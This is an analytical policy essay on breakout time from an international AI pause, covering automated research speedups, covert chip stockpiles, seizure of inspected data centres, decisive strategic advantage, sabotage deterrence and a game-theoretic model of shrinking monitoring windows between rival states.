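The supply of chips already restricts who could run automated researchers. OpenAI planned to use about eight times as much effective compute for its automated research intern as the Chinese company DeepSeek has in total, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. In leaked comments to investors, DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. He expected shortages to last at least three years. A state with a similar shortage could steal a model able to do research and still make progress far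 more slowly than an American company.

IFP adds that data could run short. AI might also keep improving in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, without getting much better at messy real-world work. IFP notes that companies may even need full automation just to keep progress at its present rate.

These objections make a modest acceleration more plausible than an explosive one, but none of them shows that progress would not speed up at all. The difference between modest and explosive acceleration matters to governments that need several months to respond.

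### How fast is too fast for a response

Suppose the event other states most want to prevent would come two years after the violator automates its research if progress continued at the pace before automation. Suppose also that those states start responding on the day the violator automates. In the earlier example, they needed seven months to respond, or three and a half if they had prepared in advance.

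| Speed of progress after automation | Time to the later event | With a seven-month response | With a prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24 months | 17 months early | 20.5 months early |
| 2 times | 12 months | 5 months early | 8.5 months early |
| 5 times | 4.8 months | 2.2 months late | 1.3 months early |
| 10 times | 2.4 months | 4.6 months late | 1.1 months late |

Unprepared governments would respond too late if progress became more than about 3.4 times as fast, and prepared governments would if it became more than about seven times as fast. A sustained doubling, the level Anthropic watches for, would halve the time available to both groups but still leave them enough. If the prepared governments learned of the speedup three months after it happened, they would be too late even if progress were only five times as fast.

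To reach some later endpoints, a state would also have to turn better AI into robots, factories and weapons, and other states might see it building them. Automated researchers need chips and electricity, so a government that could switch off a violator's data centres could stop its research even after the violator had automated it. Other states couldn't stop a team of human experts that way. The violator would keep its copies of the model but would need other chips to run them.

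The third step of the argument is therefore too strong as a general rule. Other states must finish responding before AI research is automated only if they expect a large acceleration or can't respond quickly afterwards. A government that would rely on sanctions, defensive stockpiles or new data centres of its own should assume that it can't respond quickly. Treating automated research as the deadline is a sensible precaution for such a government, even though nobody has shown that the acceleration would be large.

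### Forecasts of the gap

Automated coding might serve as an early warning if other states knew how long the violator would then need to reach superhuman research. Published forecasts of that gap vary a lot. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, placed superhuman coders in March 2027 and superhuman AI researchers five months later, in August. *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied the scenario, expected the whole period of rapid software-driven improvement to last from months to years.

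Other forecasts give a date for automated research without saying when automated coding will arrive. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will come by 2028, according to IFP. OpenAI's schedule allows about 18 months between its research intern and its automated researcher. A simple model by METR has AI doing over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. These dates are roughly one to six years after October 2026, when AI could already do a good deal of the work. The companies' dates are partly targets, and companies have commercial reasons to sound confident.

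Forecasts vary mostly because they divide an uncertain amount of work by an uncertain speed. If human researchers would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, an average twofold speed-up would cut that to two years, and a tenfold speed-up would cut it to about five months. A short forecast therefore assumes a large acceleration, so a government can't use it as evidence that the acceleration will happen.

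The AI Futures Project updated its model in December 2025 and let readers change the assumptions to see how the predicted dates moved. Much of the model rests on public evidence, hapticpaper notes, but many of its numbers are judgement calls. A government could use such a model to see which assumptions affect the dates, but it shouldn't rely on any single date to work out how much warning it would have.

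### Half a million hidden chips

Most forecasts describe a rich company working in the open, but a secret project would have far fewer chips. The most detailed published estimate for a secret project is in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to slow down AI. The plan, called Plan A, delays superintelligence until 2040. Without it, the group expects superintelligence in 2030.

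In the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries find nearly all existing chips, move them to data centres that each side can audit, and jointly control the supply of new ones. They then raise the permitted level of AI together until the mid-2030s, when they pause at around the level of the most brilliant people. The post, by a blogger who did some of the writing for the scenario, reports the scenario's estimate that the countries would trace 98.5% of existing chips. The estimate assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train the most dangerous AI it can.

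In the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, with around half used for AI research and development. The project therefore has 1/400 of the world's chips, and about a thirtieth of what a leading American company had before the deal. If 500,000 is 1.5% of China's chips, China would have about 33 million, a sixth of the world's stock.

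Astral Codex Ten reports that the project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. It would automate its research some time earlier, since that step comes before both.

One reader thought a decade was far too long and pointed out that the deal takes effect only about a year before a race would have produced superintelligence. The authors replied that compute is a main driver of progress and that the project has very little of it. A rough calculation supports them. If the remaining year of work takes a fixed amount of computation, a project with a thirtieth of the chips would need 30 years to do it.

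The project should take less than 30 years because methods improve in the meantime. If the same chips can do 3 times as much useful work each year, a thirtyfold shortage disappears in about three years. If they can do 1.5 times as much, it takes a little over eight years, and at 1.3 times, about 13. This is a rough check because it treats better methods as a perfect substitute for chips, but it suggests that an estimate of more than a decade requires methods to improve much more slowly than they have in recent years.

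The plan tries to bring that about by steering companies towards making progress with more chips instead of better methods, because a hidden project can copy only the methods. But it also makes all AI research public, so the hidden project would get nearly every new method without having to develop it. If research kept producing methods at anything like the recent rate, the project could finish years earlier than the plan's estimate.

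The long estimate also depends on chips severely limiting research, the same claim critics use to argue against a rapid acceleration. A government can't consistently assume that scarce chips would slow hidden projects but still let automated researchers progress rapidly. If ideas mattered more than chips, progress after automation would be faster and a small secret project would be more dangerous.

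The number of hidden chips is plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is more than the whole covert project and was about a third of all the computing power in China. Governments might trace many of those chips through sales records, but the comparison suggests that the hidden share could be far above 1.5% if an agreement began soon, before the declared stock had grown. A project lasting more than a decade would also be hard to sustain, because if chips last about five years, it would have to replace all of them at least twice from a supply that inspectors control.

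The AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, according to a passage that a reader quoted on the group's blog. The group concludes that such a project would not be worth starting. The reader objected that China might gain from the deal anyway because it would slow down the United States, so a covert project with a small chance of success could be a cheap addition. The group says its members disagreed about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

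### Seizing the declared data centres

A state that doesn't care about secrecy can move much faster by expelling the inspectors and taking over the data centres it has declared. If it has declared 98.5% of its chips, those data centres hold about 66 times as many chips as the hidden 1.5%. Work that would take 12 years on the hidden chips would take a little over two months on the declared ones, assuming speed rises in proportion to the number of chips.

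Other states would probably learn of the seizure within a day, because their own inspectors would be leaving. They would still have less time to respond than in the covert case. If they took eight years to discover the hidden project, they would have four years left, but an open seizure would leave them only two months. Even the prepared governments from the earlier example, which need three and a half months to respond, would be too late.

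Two months is probably too short, since 66 times as many chips would not make every experiment finish 66 times as fast. But the violator may start much closer to the endpoint than a hidden project does. In *AI 2040*, the declared data centres would legally run AI as capable as the best human experts by the mid-2030s. Such AI could presumably already do AI research, and the agreement would prevent this only by controlling what work the AI does, so breakout to automated research would take only as long as giving the AI new instructions.

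The plan relies on destroying chips quickly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a deal in which each side would hold kill switches for the data centres that the other builds afterwards. The countries could also build these data centres abroad, with American sites in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war. If kill switches destroyed 90% of the declared chips on the first day, the violator would be left with about 7.6 times its hidden stock, and the two months would become about 19 months, which would give the prepared governments plenty of time. But the switches would cover only chips installed after the deal, so they would do little in its first years, when most of the stock would be older.

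### An event inside a laboratory

A state can automate its AI research without building anything new. Its existing chips draw about the same power whether they serve customers or run automated researchers. Outsiders know that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026 only because Anthropic published the figure, and a violator would not publish such a figure.

Training limits would also miss much of the activity. Automated researchers mostly use models that are already trained, and many of their experiments can be small. Under MIRI's draft agreement, developers don't need approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do nearly 350 runs of that size every day. Monitors would have to see what the models were working on as well as how much the chips computed, and the developer would be reluctant to show them that work.

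Even the developer may not know when a sustained doubling in its speed of progress begins, because it can confirm the doubling only after it has lasted for some time. If confirmation took six months, the company would by then have made as much progress as it previously made in a year. Outsiders who relied on public models would need longer. They might wait for three releases before trusting a change in the trend, which would take about nine months if releases came every three months, even if the company held nothing back.

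People inside the laboratory would notice sooner, when their own jobs changed. IFP recommends that companies publish data on how much of their research they have automated and that Congress protect whistleblowers. American law could reveal such evidence in the United States but not in a secret laboratory run by a foreign government. To detect automation there, IFP wants intelligence agencies to collect more information on foreign AI development and find ways to monitor compute without the other country's cooperation.

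## Decisive strategic advantage as the endpoint

Some people measure breakout to the point when the violator could make its rivals obey, because a state could automate its AI research and still be unable to do that. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A state with this advantage would prevail whatever its rivals then did, so a response has to work before the violator gains it.

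Most advantages are much smaller than a decisive strategic advantage. A country with the best AI has a capability lead, but it may have no way to turn that lead into power over anyone. A military edge may not be enough either. The United States has far stronger armed forces than North Korea, yet it can't safely dictate to a government with nuclear weapons. Being first doesn't guarantee dominance either. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it did not dominate the world.

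*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military dominance that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries but not stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome their nuclear forces too. If any rival has a nuclear arsenal, only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition. Subnuclear dominance would probably come sooner, and might be just as bad as a monopoly for a country without nuclear weapons, so states would have to agree which level to measure to.

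Nobody has a test for decisive strategic advantage. People disagree even about historical cases, as in the discussion of KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter. One reader offered the example of the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local rebels had helped the Spaniards. Readers also disagreed about whether the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities as soon as it had the bomb. One pointed out that the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its territory and most of its industry.

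The violator might not know whether it has a decisive advantage either. Another reader argued that the United States would have refused a gamble with equal odds of global dominance and its own destruction. A state might therefore not dare to use a decisive advantage, or might start a war without one because it believes it would win.

### An endpoint that moves when rivals do

How much AI would give a state a decisive advantage depends on what its rivals have, whereas a significant quantity of uranium-235 is 25 kg regardless of what other countries own. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that was enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

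Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, has applied this idea to covert projects. He suggested that one with 100,000 chips would gain little geostrategic advantage under Plan A, in which the two countries keep advancing together, but might gain a good deal in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. The scenario has 200 million chips in the world, so the project would have one in every 2,000. If dismantling had left everyone else with 10,000 working chips in total, the project would have ten times as many.

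A reader objected that dominance would be harder to achieve in a world that had dismantled its chip industry, because other states would notice and bomb any state that began to build robot factories and fleets of drones. Under Plan A, the reader argued, a violator could connect its secret AI to big data centres and robots that already existed. Both views may be right, since dismantling the chip industry makes it easier to get a large lead in AI but harder to turn that lead into power.

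Counter-build moves the endpoint further away. If the other countries in the dismantled world brought 40,000 chips out of storage, the project's tenfold lead would shrink to twofold. But they could not quickly make new chips, because they would have destroyed the factories. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), proposes measuring "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time a country would need to turn its computing power to a national purpose after its government decided to do so. A country with many scattered chips and a long latency might be unable to move the endpoint in time.

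Better defences also push this endpoint further away. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient. If a country can keep its networks, power supply and armed forces working through an AI-assisted attack, its rival needs a larger lead to dominate it. Resilience therefore lengthens breakout time to this endpoint without requiring anyone to train a stronger model, though it does not lengthen breakout time to the compute cap.

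### From a trained model to world domination

To get from a powerful model to dominance, the violator would have to run the model at scale, use it to attack networks or produce weapons, and then deal with nuclear retaliation. Some of this could happen within days, but much of it requires factories and would take longer.

| Step | What mainly limits the speed | Could it take only days? | What others might see |
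|---|---|---|---|
| Running many copies | Chips and electricity | Yes, on existing chips | Very little |
| Attacking networks | Finding flaws and gaining access | Yes, for some targets | Perhaps nothing until the damage |
| Designing weapons | Computation, then physical tests | Only the computation | The tests |
| Producing weapons and robots | Factories, materials and power | No | Construction and purchases |
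| Overcoming nuclear forces | Finding or stopping nearly every warhead | Only if hacking or deception could do it | New sensors and interceptors, if it needed them |

The same chips that trained a model can run it, so the first step involves little delay. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Together, the copies would do as much thinking as a million people, but they would still have to wait for experiments.

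Attacks on networks could also be quick and have lasting effects. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how hackers might make digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes until the surges burned out transformers, which can take years to replace. Such an attack could leave a country without power for a long time, but it would not sink the country's submarines.

Production is much slower. Suppose a state has 10,000 military robots and needs 10 million, a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. If its factory capacity and fleet both double every six months, the build-up takes five years. Even at an extraordinary doubling time of two months, it would take 20 months, and other states would have plenty of evidence of the build-up to observe.

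It is unclear how much a state could achieve with AI without building anything. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report on hardware that could verify or enforce AI agreements, say it is difficult to predict whether better AI could greatly strengthen a military through strategic genius, hacking or extremely effective persuasion alone. The Spaniards in Mexico relied on allied soldiers for much of their fighting, and a state with an AI that was very good at recruiting allies might not need to produce an army of its own. If that is possible, breakout time to dominance could be months or even years shorter than an estimate based on counting factories.

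### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that a lead in AI could become decisive. A missile defence has to work almost perfectly to make an attacker safe from retaliation. If 100 warheads survive a first strike, about as many as one American missile submarine can carry, and the defence has a 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all is about 0.6%. At 99% per warhead it is only 37%, and reaching 90% takes 99.9% per warhead. These figures assume that the interceptions are independent, and a flaw that affected every interceptor would make the odds much worse.

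The United States tried to build such a defence in the 1980s through the Strategic Defense Initiative. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the project proved unfeasible despite heavy investment, but they still list an AI-designed missile defence among the weapons that might end mutual deterrence. They also suggest that AI might find mobile launchers, make the ocean "transparent" so that submarines could no longer hide, or create deceptions that conceal an attack.

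Pruet and colleagues use submarines as an illustration, not a forecast. If AI made undersea sensing progress ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century of progress at its usual pace in the following decade. Before the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, detection technology would be about fifty years beyond what it would otherwise have been when that submarine retired. Better superconductors would make more sensitive detectors practical. AI has shown some promise in the search for better superconductors, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

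Even after a discovery, the violator would still have to manufacture the sensors, spread them through the oceans, track every submarine at once and destroy them all at about the same time as the launchers on land. Meanwhile, its rivals could build decoys or change how they patrol. Hacking the rivals' nuclear command systems would avoid most of this work, but the violator would be risking its own cities on an attack it could never fully rehearse. It seems unlikely that any government would consider this safe soon after automating its research, but it is much harder to say whether one would after several decades' worth of scientific progress.

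### Would a short lead last?

Sceptics also doubt that a brief lead would matter much. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well armed forces assimilate it. He compared forces that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Rivals can copy or steal methods while the leader is still reorganising. RAND, an American research organisation, adds that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it was better at managing the risks and recovering from AI-related disruption.

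The AI researcher Paul Christiano made an economic version of the argument in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion. Someone had suggested that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even a gain that large would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let it take theirs. He made an exception for a rapid and unexpected jump in capability, which could make a small group's resources far more valuable than everyone else's.

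His numbers are less reassuring when the violator is a state. The United States already produces about a quarter of the world's output and has an army to protect its assets, so it would need a far smaller gain than a company would.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that an AI lead could grow over time, unlike the American nuclear lead. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, whereas atomic bombs did not help American scientists invent the next weapon. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a rival that took a year to copy it would by then be behind by what used to be a decade of progress. This argument depends on a large acceleration, for which there is still little evidence, and on the leader keeping its methods secret for the whole year.

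Governments may act before anyone settles whether AI can give a state a decisive strategic advantage. Frelinger and Mueller say the race is driven by the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". States in a RAND mathematical model similarly weigh the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived risks. A state might therefore break an agreement to pursue an advantage that it could never have obtained.

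### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think threats could deter a state from seeking a decisive advantage through AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each state would hold back because it expected rivals to disable its AI project before the project could produce such an advantage. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

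A state could escalate its sabotage gradually, first spying on the project, then quietly corrupting its training data or making its chips fail more often. If that was not enough, it could openly attack the cooling and power systems with malware and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear to one another in advance and to put data centres far from cities.

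They consider data centres very hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build. A gigawatt-scale site that takes 12 months to build above ground could therefore take three to five years underground, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Rivals could not count on that delay if a state had already buried its data centres for permitted work before breaking the agreement.

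MAIM is partly an alternative to a pause, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. But the parties to a pause could use the same methods to enforce it. Agencies could carry out sabotage quickly if they had prepared it in advance, but like the strikes on Iran, it would probably cause only a limited delay.

MAIM relies on the premise that superintelligence leads to world domination, which Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists as the first of the proposal's four main points. If the premise is wrong, states that follow MAIM would risk a war to prevent something that was never going to happen. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

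### Seeing a bid for dominance in time

Saboteurs have to know which projects to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons why they may not:

- Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress if the decisive improvement is a new algorithm. DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025.
- A breakthrough could come too quickly for rivals to understand it and act.
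- Many laboratories at many sites may share the work.
- The spying itself could provoke the other side, because an agent who can monitor a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

A state that can't observe its rivals well might miss a real bid for dominance, or it might attack a rival that is only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. Suppose 5 out of 100 suspicious projects are real bids, and intelligence agencies flag 90% of real bids and 10% of harmless projects. They would flag four or five real bids and nine or ten harmless projects, so a government that sabotaged every flagged project would be wrong about two times in three.

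Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they don't have to rely on spying alone. They also hope that AI inspectors could one day examine a project and report only whether it is dangerous. AI Frontiers replies that such inspectors do not exist and may arrive too late.

The objection is strongest for the early stages, when the violator is improving its AI inside ordinary-looking buildings. It is weaker for the later stages, because a state that needs millions of robots or sensors throughout an ocean can't easily hide them. Its rivals could recognise what it was doing without knowing anything about its algorithms, but by then they might be unable to stop it.

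### Running out of responses before the clock runs out

Breakout time is longer when measured to a decisive strategic advantage than to the earlier endpoints, because it includes everything the violator does after training its model. *AI 2040* estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach this endpoint. Governments have less time than that to use most of their possible responses, which stop working at different dates before the violator reaches the endpoint.

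In the nuclear case, an air strike on an enrichment plant works about as well in the last month before breakout as in the first. An AI violator gets stronger along the way. It may stockpile enough chips to survive an embargo, use its AI to secure its networks against hackers, and eventually shoot down the missiles that its rivals would have used against its data centres. A response is therefore timely only if

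detection delay + response time < the time at which that response stops working.

In the earlier worked example, the violator automated its research after 18 months. Suppose it would reach a decisive strategic advantage after 48 months. The dates and response times in the table are invented.

| Response | Response time | Stops working after | Latest useful finding | Latest useful finding if the endpoint were the only limit |
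|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off chip supplies | 3 months | Month 12 | Month 9 | Month 45 |
| Counter-build | 12 months | Month 24 | Month 12 | Month 36 |
| Sabotage by hacking | 2 months | Month 20 | Month 18 | Month 46 |
| Bombing data centres | 6 months | Month 36 | Month 30 | Month 42 |

If other states discovered the violation in month 20, they could respond only by bombing the data centres, which is the response most likely to start a war. The usual subtraction would give them 28 months of warning time, wrongly implying that every response in the table was available.

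Bargaining power declines in the same way. Aarne and Petrie consider a leading state that promises not to develop particular weapons capable of undermining its rivals' nuclear deterrents. By the time somebody invented a weapon the promise did not cover, the rivals would be far behind in technology and wealth. Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to prefer using their military and economic leverage earlier, to demand a general balance of power.

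A state that expects its options to disappear also has a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. AI Frontiers warns of a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. The danger may be greatest well before anyone has a decisive advantage. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) includes a debate over whether the ambiguous period before human-level AI is riskier than the race itself.

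Pruet and colleagues point out that a state is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond. In their example of two rival states, the weaker one has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, and much more reason if they arrive abruptly. Breakout estimates are therefore awkward to publish. A figure of 48 months would calm governments but mislead them about their options. The dates in the table are more accurate, but they could tempt a government to act too soon.

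### If a brief violation could win everything

An agreement can either detect forbidden work or physically prevent it, and the possibility of a decisive advantage affects which is safer. Aarne and Petrie study "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which pair each AI chip with a tamper-resistant processor. In a verification agreement, the processor would only prove what the chip had been doing. In a ruleset agreement, it would block forbidden work, and no state could change the rules alone.

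Under a verification-only agreement, every state keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips. Aarne and Petrie write that such agreements would become "unstable and dangerous" if a state could win a decisive strategic advantage by using these chips freely for a short time, before others responded. Each state would have to worry that its rival might gamble on a quick win, however good the monitoring was.

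Aarne and Petrie do not think this describes the present. If verification worked almost in real time, the violator would have to finish the decisive action perhaps within hours, which they consider implausible for now. They expect verification agreements to be more stable overall than rulesets, because when one state leaves, the others can see it and drop their own limits at once. Under a ruleset, a state that secretly found a way around the processors could pull ahead while its rivals' chips were still locked.

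They support this with a simple model of two states. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 to each state, and let winning the race be worth *W*. If the agreement collapses, there is a probability *p* that the race ends in catastrophe, and otherwise the first state to defect wins with probability *q*. Losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. Neither state gains by defecting as long as

*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

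If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state should stay in the agreement unless it thinks its chance of winning, *q*, is above 74%. Fast detection keeps *q* close to a half, because the other side soon starts racing too. If a brief violation guaranteed victory, *q* would be 1, and the state would stay only if it put the risk of catastrophe above a third.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the inputs. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, a 56% chance of winning is enough to make defection attractive. They also concede that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 and the other inputs keep their original values, the threshold falls from 74% to 68%.

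Whether verification is enough therefore depends largely on whether dominance requires factories. If it does, other states would have months or years after the first forbidden computation in which they could still respond usefully, and monitoring could give them a real chance to do so. If hacking or persuasion could achieve dominance, they would want a way to stop the violator's chips from running. Aarne and Petrie discuss operating licences that each bloc could refuse to renew for the other's chips. If licences lasted a week, a violator could use its declared chips for at most a week after its rivals refused to renew them, unless it had found a way to defeat the licensing lock.

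## A formal model of the shrinking response window

An estimate of breakout time that is correct when an agreement begins can be much too long two years later, even if nobody has cheated, because a future violator's computing power may keep growing. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how quickly breakout time shrinks in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 preprint that appears to be the only formal model of breakout from an AI pause.

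The model has a leader that has just automated software engineering and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. If the follower secretly resumes development, its breakout time ends when it matches the leader's frozen frontier. The leader's only response is to restart its development before that happens. Gan calls the time the leader has to discover the breakout the "response window". This is the same quantity as the detection window, which is breakout time minus response time.

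### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

The follower gains capability through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026), Chinese companies distill American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and read about promising techniques in blog posts. The follower can still copy the leader's existing models and methods after the leader stops advancing.

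Let *G* be the capability gap, *a* the capability that the follower gains each month through its own research, and *δ* the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. While the leader stands still, the gap shrinks each month by

*a* + *δG*.

If the gap was *G*₀ when the leader stopped, then after *t* months it is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*) × e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*.

The follower catches up when this reaches zero. Solving for that moment gives the catch-up time,

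*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*, where *u* = *δG*₀ / *a*.

The symbol *u* is the ratio of the two sources of progress at the moment the leader stops. If *u* is 4, diffusion is contributing four times as much as the follower's own research.

Suppose the follower was keeping pace before the pause. With a six-month lead, that means it was covering a sixth of the gap each month. For the catch-up time to be 12 months, *u* has to be about 3.9 and *δ* about 0.13. The table uses those values and gives all progress as a share of the original gap.

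| Months since the leader stopped | Gap remaining | Monthly progress from own research | Monthly progress from diffusion | Total monthly progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.4% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 59% | 3.4% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| 6 | 31% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 7.5% |
| 9 | 12% | 3.4% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 12 | 0% | 3.4% | 0% | 3.4% |

The follower takes a year to close the gap, twice as long as it would at its original speed, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. After six months, it is moving at less than half its original speed and still has 31% of the gap left. It closes the rest over the next six months, mostly by its own research.

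The 12 months is an input to the formula rather than a prediction. Gan took both the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan then calculated how much diffusion would make those two figures consistent. Diffusion has to supply 94% of the follower's initial progress if the lead is four months, 80% if it is six months, and 58% if it is eight months.

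ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely. This supports the six-month lag and the idea that diffusion matters a great deal, but it doesn't measure the 80% figure.

In Gan's full model, unlike the constant-speed formula, the follower's research speeds up as its AI improves, and the follower gets more chips while it is catching up. When the full model is refitted to the same 12 months, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the initial progress. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Better security at the leader's laboratories could therefore delay the follower for about as long as restrictions on its chips would, or longer.

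### Why a compliant pause uses up the time

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause, as companies build data centres to serve their customers. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power. After a year of full compliance, the follower therefore has four times as much computing power, and its own research would go twice as fast if it broke the agreement.

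The capability gap and the share of it that diffusion closes each month are unchanged. But doubling *a* cuts *u* from 3.9 to about 2, and the constant-speed formula then gives a catch-up time of 8.2 months instead of 12. After two years, it gives 5.1 months. In the full model, the catch-up time is 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two, and it keeps falling towards zero for as long as the number of chips keeps multiplying.

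A monitoring system that takes ten months to find a violation would be in time for one that began at the start of the pause, but about six weeks late for one that began a year later. Inspectors who tested only each country's best AI would see no reason for concern, because the leader's visible advantage would not have changed.

These figures also assume that the leader can restart immediately. The prepared governments in the earlier example needed three and a half months to respond, so their window would be eight and a half months at the start and a little over two months after two years. Governments that needed seven months would have a window of five months at the start and almost none after a year and a half.

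### What monitoring is worth to each country

A shorter window requires better monitoring, and Gan asks how long both countries would be willing to pay for it. The answer depends on how much each government values the possible outcomes. The model gives both governments the same payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not respond | 20% | 3.2 |
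| Both keep the agreement | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 20% | 0.6 |

Gan derives these payoffs from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth a further 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out and the other does not respond. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Each country's payoff when both keep the agreement is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each country gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0.

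Monitoring changes this by making a breakout risky. Let *m* be the average number of findings that monitors would make per month of cheating. If the window is *w* months long, the chance that they find nothing in time is e^(−*mw*). A violator that escapes detection gets 3.2. If the leader finds out in time, it restarts, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6, and the violator also ends up with 1.0. Cheating is no better than complying if

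3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5.

This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, monitors need to make at least 0.0319 findings per month. At that rate, they would take about 31 months on average to discover a violation.

Each country must also consider the monitoring worth its cost. In the example, monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and the agreement is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so each will pay for at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings per month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives the critical window, 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement's advantage over a race.

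| Months into the pause | Window in months | Findings needed per month | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months by month 18.9. Gan calls an agreement "supportable" up to that date, meaning that both countries could accept it voluntarily and neither would gain by cheating. By month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Cooperation before month 18.9 is possible but not assured, because if each government expects the other to race, racing remains the best choice for both.

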